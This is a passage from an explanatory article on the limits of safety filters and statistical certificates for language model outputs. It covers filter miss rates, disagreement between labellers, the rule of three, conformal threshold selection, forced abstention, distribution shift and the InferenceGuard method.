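| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 2.0 |

The baseline injury filter divided the odds by about 910, but it had a much easier task, with one narrow constraint and training texts from the same generator, and its threshold was far stricter. Hu's collections include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and several of the specialised filters more often missed kinds of harm that their documentation doesn't cover. The results for Llama-3.1-8B also show why a low miss rate is not enough. It missed few harmful items because it flagged almost everything, so it would divide the odds by only two.

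In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 1,535 of the 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses (3.7%) were harmful. If WildGuard had the same error rates on these responses as on Hu's items, about one in 210 of the responses it accepted would still be harmful. The real figure could be quite different, since miss rates vary with the generator and the kind of text.

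### When people disagree about what counts as a violation

Measuring these error rates requires knowing which texts violate the constraint. For properties such as harm or formality, human judgement is the standard, and people disagree. In a check of the labels for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one person marked 161 pairs as harmful and another marked 103. The estimated violation rate therefore depends heavily on who labels the texts.

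Researchers often measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, reports an average kappa of 0.31 when labellers judged whether a response was harmful. They disagreed on 143 of 525 responses. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for responses that might express pity, where kappa was 0.09.

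In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models also gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples from one safety dataset, and the researchers expect more disagreement among people. Outputs may be harder to judge than inputs, because labellers in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages, agreed less often on responses than on prompts.

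Labellers often disagree most on the texts that matter most for measuring a filter. Two labellers in the injury study disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets, but on 10.2% of those that people had written to fool the filter. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on borderline prompts selected from the mistakes of a strong filter. Another person may therefore accept some of the texts counted as a filter's misses, and may call some of its apparent successes violations.

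Training a better classifier on the same labels does not solve this. Even if a checker agrees with one person on every text, a second person might judge that 1% of the accepted texts violate the constraint.

One option is to reject every text that any labeller might object to. Ziegler and colleagues did something similar when they counted "unsure" labels as injuries in training and set a strict threshold. This worked for injuries because there were few doubtful cases and plenty of harmless alternatives. It would reject more text for a property like those in *DisaBench*, where people disputed 27% of the responses.

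Another option is to define the constraint in terms of a particular classifier's score, as in the GUARD experiment with positive story endings. The checker is then exact by definition, but the guarantee covers only the score, and a reader may still find an ending sad. A formality classifier could be used the same way for FUDGE's translations, with the same limitation.

### Why labelled tests can miss rare failures

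A labelled test can estimate a filter's error rates for a particular generator and kind of prompt, and reveal large differences between filters. Measuring a small miss rate takes a great many labels. Only 2.4% of the snippets in the injury test contained an injury, so a filter that misses one injury in 1,000 would miss about one in every 41,000 random snippets. Labelling only accepted sentences would be slightly more efficient. If the failure rate were 3 in 100,000, about one accepted sentence in 33,000 would be a violation.

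At such low rates, a few wrong labels can change the result. The baseline filter's estimate depends on two misses, and the labellers disagreed on 391 snippets. If the filter also accepted two injurious snippets that were wrongly labelled harmless, the true number of misses in the test set would be four. Confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for labelling errors.

A test can also miss violations that come mostly from rare prompts. In the earlier example, one prompt in 1,000 accounts for about 95% of the violations if the program has no limit on draws. A test with one text for each of 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. Even if it contains one, the filter will probably reject the single text drawn for it, and the test will count this as a success. In use, the program would keep drawing texts and eventually accept one.

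Ziegler and colleagues' weights correct for this only when a miss appears in the test. The weights ranged from 1 to 100 and added up to roughly the number of prompts, so one more miss on a prompt with a weight of 100 would have raised the baseline filter's estimated failure rate from 3 to about 100 in 100,000. The researchers thought their sample probably lacked a few high-weight misses, so the true failure rate could be substantially higher than their estimate, and their intervals are probably too narrow.

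## Statistical certificates: what a sample of outputs can promise

When no exact checker exists, a developer can still label a sample of outputs and calculate an upper limit on the violation rate, with a stated level of confidence. This limit depends on how the developer drew the sample.

### What a clean test proves

If a sampler violates the constraint with probability p, the chance that n independent outputs contain no violation is (1 − p)^n. For p = 3/n, this is about e^(−3), or 5%, and it is lower for any larger p. A tester who finds no violation in n outputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

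| Outputs tested, all clean | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations per billion outputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 58 billion | 0.000000005% | 0.05 |

The sizes in the top two rows come from AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts, and from the largest of eight such sets reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). A model with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing all 520 AdvBench prompts. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

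Bounding the violation rate at one in a million takes about three million clean outputs, all of which someone has to label. A system that meets this bound could still produce 1,000 violations in a billion outputs. To have a 95% chance of producing no violations in a billion outputs, the system needs a rate below about one in 19 billion, and establishing that rate would take 58 billion clean outputs. No number of clean outputs brings the bound to zero, so testing alone cannot guarantee that every output meets the constraint.

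The bound also assumes that the test outputs are independent and that their prompts are like those the system will receive in use. Several outputs for one prompt are not independent, so 25 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts may provide no more evidence than one output for each. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. If a checker misses a share m of the violations, the bound rises to 3/(n(1 − m)), so missing half of them doubles the bound.

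### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

A clean test measures a finished system. Conformal methods instead use labelled examples to set a filter's threshold so that the expected error on new data stays below a chosen level α. This bound holds no matter how inaccurate the filter's scores are, although a poor filter must withhold more texts.

Suppose a filter gives every text a risk score between 0 and 1. The program returns a text if its score is no higher than a threshold λ, and otherwise returns nothing. A failure occurs when the program returns a text that violates the constraint. Raising λ can add failures but never remove any. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, prove that a simple rule controls failures of this kind. The developer labels n calibration texts and, from a list fixed in advance, picks the largest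 λ for which

(failures among the calibration texts + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

A new text then causes a failure with probability at most α. If no threshold on the list qualifies, the program returns nothing.

In an example with 19 calibration texts and α = 0.1, four violate the constraint, with scores of 0.35, 0.45, 0.72 and 0.90.

| Threshold | Failures | (Failures + 1) / 20 | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
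| 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 | yes |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.10 | yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.15 | no |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.20 | no |

The developer picks 0.4. At most one of the 19 calibration texts causes a failure at this threshold. Ignoring ties, if the new text causes a failure, it must be one of the two violating texts with the lowest scores among all 20. Each of the 20 texts is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a failure is at most 2/20, or 10%.

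Treating each text as equally likely to be the new one assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the texts would not change the probability of the data. This assumption holds if all the texts come independently from the same mix of prompts and the same generator, and are labelled by the same rules. It generally fails when users start asking different questions or the developer updates the model. It can also fail if the program redraws rejected texts but the calibration set contains only one draw per prompt.

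The 10% is a share of all texts, including those the program withholds. Suppose 12 of the 15 satisfying texts in the example score 0.4 or less. The program then returns 13 of the 19 texts, or 68%. At that rate, up to about 15% of the returned texts could violate the constraint and the guarantee would still hold.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration samples. If thresholds are finely spaced and more than 10% of all texts violate the constraint, about 42% of samples of 19 texts lead to a threshold with a true failure rate above 10%. Since a developer has only one sample, many methods offer a stronger guarantee, that the error is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample. Meeting this guarantee requires a safety margin. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, thresholds chosen by the observed error alone failed to meet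 it in 147 of 190 evaluations. Their average failure rates were between 29% and 48%, against an allowed 5%. A rule with a margin lowered the averages to between 1.5% and 2.7%, with 51 to 165 fewer decisions per 1,000.

Very low error levels require as many labels here as in a clean test. The fraction in the rule is always at least 1/(n + 1), so α = 0.000001 requires at least 999,999 labelled texts. With exactly that many, the threshold must exclude every violation among them.

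### Averages that hide difficult prompts

The conformal guarantee, like a satisfaction rate, is an average over prompts, so it can hold even if outputs often fail on difficult prompts. A separate guarantee for each prompt would be more useful, but no method can provide one from a finite calibration set without further assumptions. Most new prompts do not appear in the calibration data, so the data cannot rule out that every output for a particular new prompt fails.

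In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) aim for a guarantee that holds within groups of prompts. A language model writes up to 20 candidate answers, and a separate model scores each one. The system returns every candidate that passes a threshold, and this set is guaranteed to contain at least one correct answer with probability 1 − α. The method, CFC, calculates the threshold from features of the prompt, such as the average score of its candidates, so harder prompts get a looser threshold. If the features divide the prompts into groups, the guarantee holds within each group.

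Ye and colleagues compared CFC with a single threshold for all prompts on simulated data, trivia questions from TriviaQA and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On TriviaQA and GSM8K, they tested a version that keeps the full set and adds a margin, and a trimmed version that drops any answers after the best-scoring one.

| Test and target | Method | Sets with a correct answer | In the worst group | Average set size |
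|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | Single threshold | 90.2% | 57.4% | 16.7 |
| | CFC | 90.3% | 88.7% | 15.5 |
| TriviaQA, 80% | Single threshold | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.43 |
| | CFC, trimmed | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.21 |
| | CFC with margin | 80.1% | 76.3% | 1.72 |
| GSM8K, 95% | Single threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| | CFC, trimmed | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| | CFC with margin | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

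The single threshold met its target on average in every test but did much worse on the hardest group. CFC with a margin narrowed that gap. The theorem covers only full sets, and the trimmed version missed its target on TriviaQA. The margin also allows a certificate for the threshold actually in use, but it too holds only on average over all prompts.

With a target of 65% on TriviaQA, the trimmed version returned 0.78 answers on average, so it must have abstained on at least 22% of the questions. On GSM8K, the version with a margin returned nearly all five candidates. A set with one correct answer can contain several wrong ones, so the guarantee is of limited use to a system that has to return a single text. If none of the candidates is correct, no threshold can put a correct answer in the set.

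### How much a system must withhold

A filter can meet any error limit by withholding everything, so its certificate is only useful alongside the share of outputs it returns. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of its outputs, the system returns a share r of them, and at most a share α of the returned outputs may be wrong. The returned outputs then contain at most αr of the errors. The remaining errors, at least μ − αr, must be among the withheld outputs, which make up 1 − r of the total. So μ − αr ≤ 1 − r, and therefore

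share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this minimum to test whether a target is realistic. A 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24% when finding names in news text, and would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to reach 10%. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42% would have to withhold at least 35.6%. These minimums assume a score that separates right from wrong outputs perfectly. By the same formula, a system that fails on 56% of couplets, as FUDGE did, would have to withhold at least 55.6% of them to reduce failures to 1%.

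Kotte tested six open models on finding names, answering questions, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting data as JSON. The errors were in content, such as a wrong account number in a perfectly formatted JSON document. Combining the models with eight datasets, up to six confidence scores and four error limits from 5% to 20% gave 716 configurations. Each used 60% of the examples for calibration, with δ set to 0.1. A configuration counted as certified if the upper bound on its error was within the limit at some threshold.

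Tighter bounds certified more configurations. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of calibration outputs that pass the threshold. At δ = 0.1, 600 outputs without an error are barely enough to certify an error rate of at most 5%, although an exact binomial calculation for a single threshold would need only 45. Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 configurations (7.1%). Bernstein's inequality, which gives a smaller margin when the errors vary little, certified 72 (10.1%).

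The most successful method, which certified 80 configurations (11.2%), is based on betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each calibration output in turn, winning a little when the output is correct and losing more when it is wrong. If the true error were at or above α, the bets would be fair at best, and the gambler would have at most a 10% chance of reaching ten dollars. Reaching ten dollars therefore certifies the threshold at δ = 0.1.

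Even with this method, the system would have to abstain on every input in 89% of configurations. In the 80 certified configurations, it abstained on an average of 11.5% of inputs. None of them exceeded its error limit on the test data, and over five random splits, only one of 409 did. Most tasks were too hard to certify, with average error between 33% and 80% on every dataset except JSON extraction, where it was 3.3%. Raising the limit to 40% allowed certification in 28% of the configurations for finding names, 13% for answering questions and 19% for multiple-choice questions.

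### Certificates from small samples

A guarantee with δ = 0.1 allows a procedure to issue wrong certificates for up to 10% of calibration samples. If the procedure issues certificates for only 5% of samples and abstains on the rest, it meets this guarantee even if every certificate is wrong. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, proves that if a procedure issues a certificate with probability P, the guarantee limits the share of wrong certificates only to δ/P, so all of them can be wrong when P is δ or less.

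Balaji simulated this with known error rates. In one setting, 22% of all solutions were wrong, the limit was half of that, and there were 78 calibration problems. The standard procedure issued a certificate for 0.4% of calibration samples, and 69% of these certificates were wrong, so less than 0.3% of all samples led to a wrong certificate. For most of the wrong certificates, the error rate was only slightly above the limit, typically by 4% to 12% of the limit. In another setting, with a better score, an easier limit and 154 problems, the procedure issued a certificate for 56% of samples, and 0.3% of these certificates were wrong.

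Small samples cause abstention because a certificate needs a minimum number of accepted solutions. The standard procedure tests up to 20 thresholds, so it allows each only a twentieth of δ, or 0.5%. For a limit of 10%, a certificate requires at least 51 accepted solutions with no errors, since 0.9⁵¹ is just below 0.5%. A limit of 5% requires at least 104.

Balaji's main experiment had seven open models solve GSM8K problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. The error limit was three quarters of each model's usual error. Averaged over models and three kinds of score, the standard procedure issued a certificate for 10% of calibration samples and accepted 5% of solutions. Balaji's improved procedure uses separate training data to fix the thresholds, then tests them in order, starting with one that accepts enough solutions to pass. Because it stops at the first failure, it can use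 the full δ in every test. It issued certificates for 28% of samples and accepted 16% of solutions.

More labels help if the score is informative. In a simulation with a score that ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 76% of the time, about 200 labeled problems were enough for a certificate in most samples, and about 500 were enough to accept half of the solutions. With a score that ranked them correctly 66% of the time, even 3,000 labeled problems were not enough to accept half.

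### When the data change after calibration

Both studies also tested what happens without exchangeability. Kotte calibrated on one dataset and applied the threshold to a harder one, and 14 of 16 transfers exceeded the limit. An adaptive method that adjusts the threshold after each returned output also failed in 14 of 16, however fast it adjusted. A monitor that also received the correct labels of withheld outputs stayed within the limit in all 16. Kotte proves that a system that gets feedback only on the outputs it returns cannot guarantee the limit under every possible change unless it returns nothing.

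Balaji moved thresholds from GSM8K to other reasoning tests. The error exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than the limit, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. In the median case, the error rate among accepted solutions was 94% of the rate among all solutions to the new task, so the filter had almost no effect.

Selecting outputs by the filter's own score causes a similar problem. For one model and score, keeping the highest-scoring of 32 solutions raised the error among accepted solutions from 0.87 to 1.52 times the limit. The overall share of failures still stayed below 10%, because most calibration samples led to a threshold that accepted nothing. Calibrating on solutions selected in the same way makes the guarantee valid again, but in three of the four main cases, the system then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions. Since a certificate based on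 the base model's texts doesn't carry over to reweighted texts, a developer who combines reweighting with a filter should calibrate the filter on reweighted texts.

### "Almost surely safe" generation

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee for every response rather than for the average. They treat text generation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices under a limit. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each choice is the next token. A finished response has a task cost, which is low if the response is helpful. Each token also has a nonnegative safety cost, and the total safety cost must stay within a budget d. The usual version of this problem limits only the average total, so individual responses can exceed d.

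Ji and colleagues add the remaining safety budget to the state. Ignoring a discount for later tokens, this budget starts at d and falls by each token's safety cost. If it reaches zero, the task cost becomes infinite. The problem is then to minimise the expected task cost, with no separate constraint.

The theorem states that if a policy achieves this minimum and the minimum is finite, its responses stay within the budget with probability one. Exceeding the budget has infinite cost, so any positive probability of doing so, however small, would make the expected cost infinite. For texts of finite length, "probability one" is a full guarantee that the policy cannot produce an over-budget text.

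The theorem assumes that at least one response to the prompt stays within the budget, and it applies only to a policy that achieves the exact minimum. Such a policy could give the same best response to a prompt every time, so the theorem does not guarantee fidelity to the base model.

Finding the exact minimum would require comparing all possible responses, so the practical system, InferenceGuard, searches a sample of them:

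1. The base model writes 128 or more continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. A learned network, the critic, estimates for each one whether the budget will last and what the final task cost will be.
3. If the critic's estimate that the budget will last is 50% or less, the continuation gets a large but finite penalty.
4. The program keeps the best quarter and extends them in the same way.

The critic has the same role as FUDGE's predictor and can make the same mistakes. It is trained on five base-model responses to each prompt, and it can fail to flag a continuation that will exceed the budget. Because the penalty is finite, it doesn't exclude any continuation. If all continuations are penalized, the program samples one more batch and then continues with what it has, so it can return a response that it has already measured as over budget.

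The table shows the share of responses within the budget for Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. The second row shows a simpler method that generates complete responses (500 for Alpaca and 200 for Beaver) and picks the best one by the same budget rule.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 75.9% |
| Best of many responses | 65.7% | 97.8% |
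| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.1% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.0% | 100% |

The gains are large, but a response from Alpaca took 71 seconds instead of 1.1, and 9% of Alpaca's responses were still over budget. The theorem's ideal policy would never go over budget if every prompt had an acceptable response. The program computes the total safety cost of every finished response, so it could restore a guarantee by returning nothing when a response is over budget. At these rates, it would return nothing for about 9% of prompts with Alpaca.

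That guarantee would cover only the budget as the cost model measures it. As in the SConE experiments, one learned model both guided the search and scored the results, and here it also supplied the critic's training labels. The theory also assumes that no cost is below zero, but Ji and colleagues report negative average safety costs for Beaver. With negative costs, harmless passages can offset a harmful one.

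Even if we accept the cost model's judgments, the perfect score comes from a limited number of responses. The dataset has 3,400 test prompts. If the test used each of them once, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.09% on the rate of over-budget responses, which would still allow about 880,000 in a billion.
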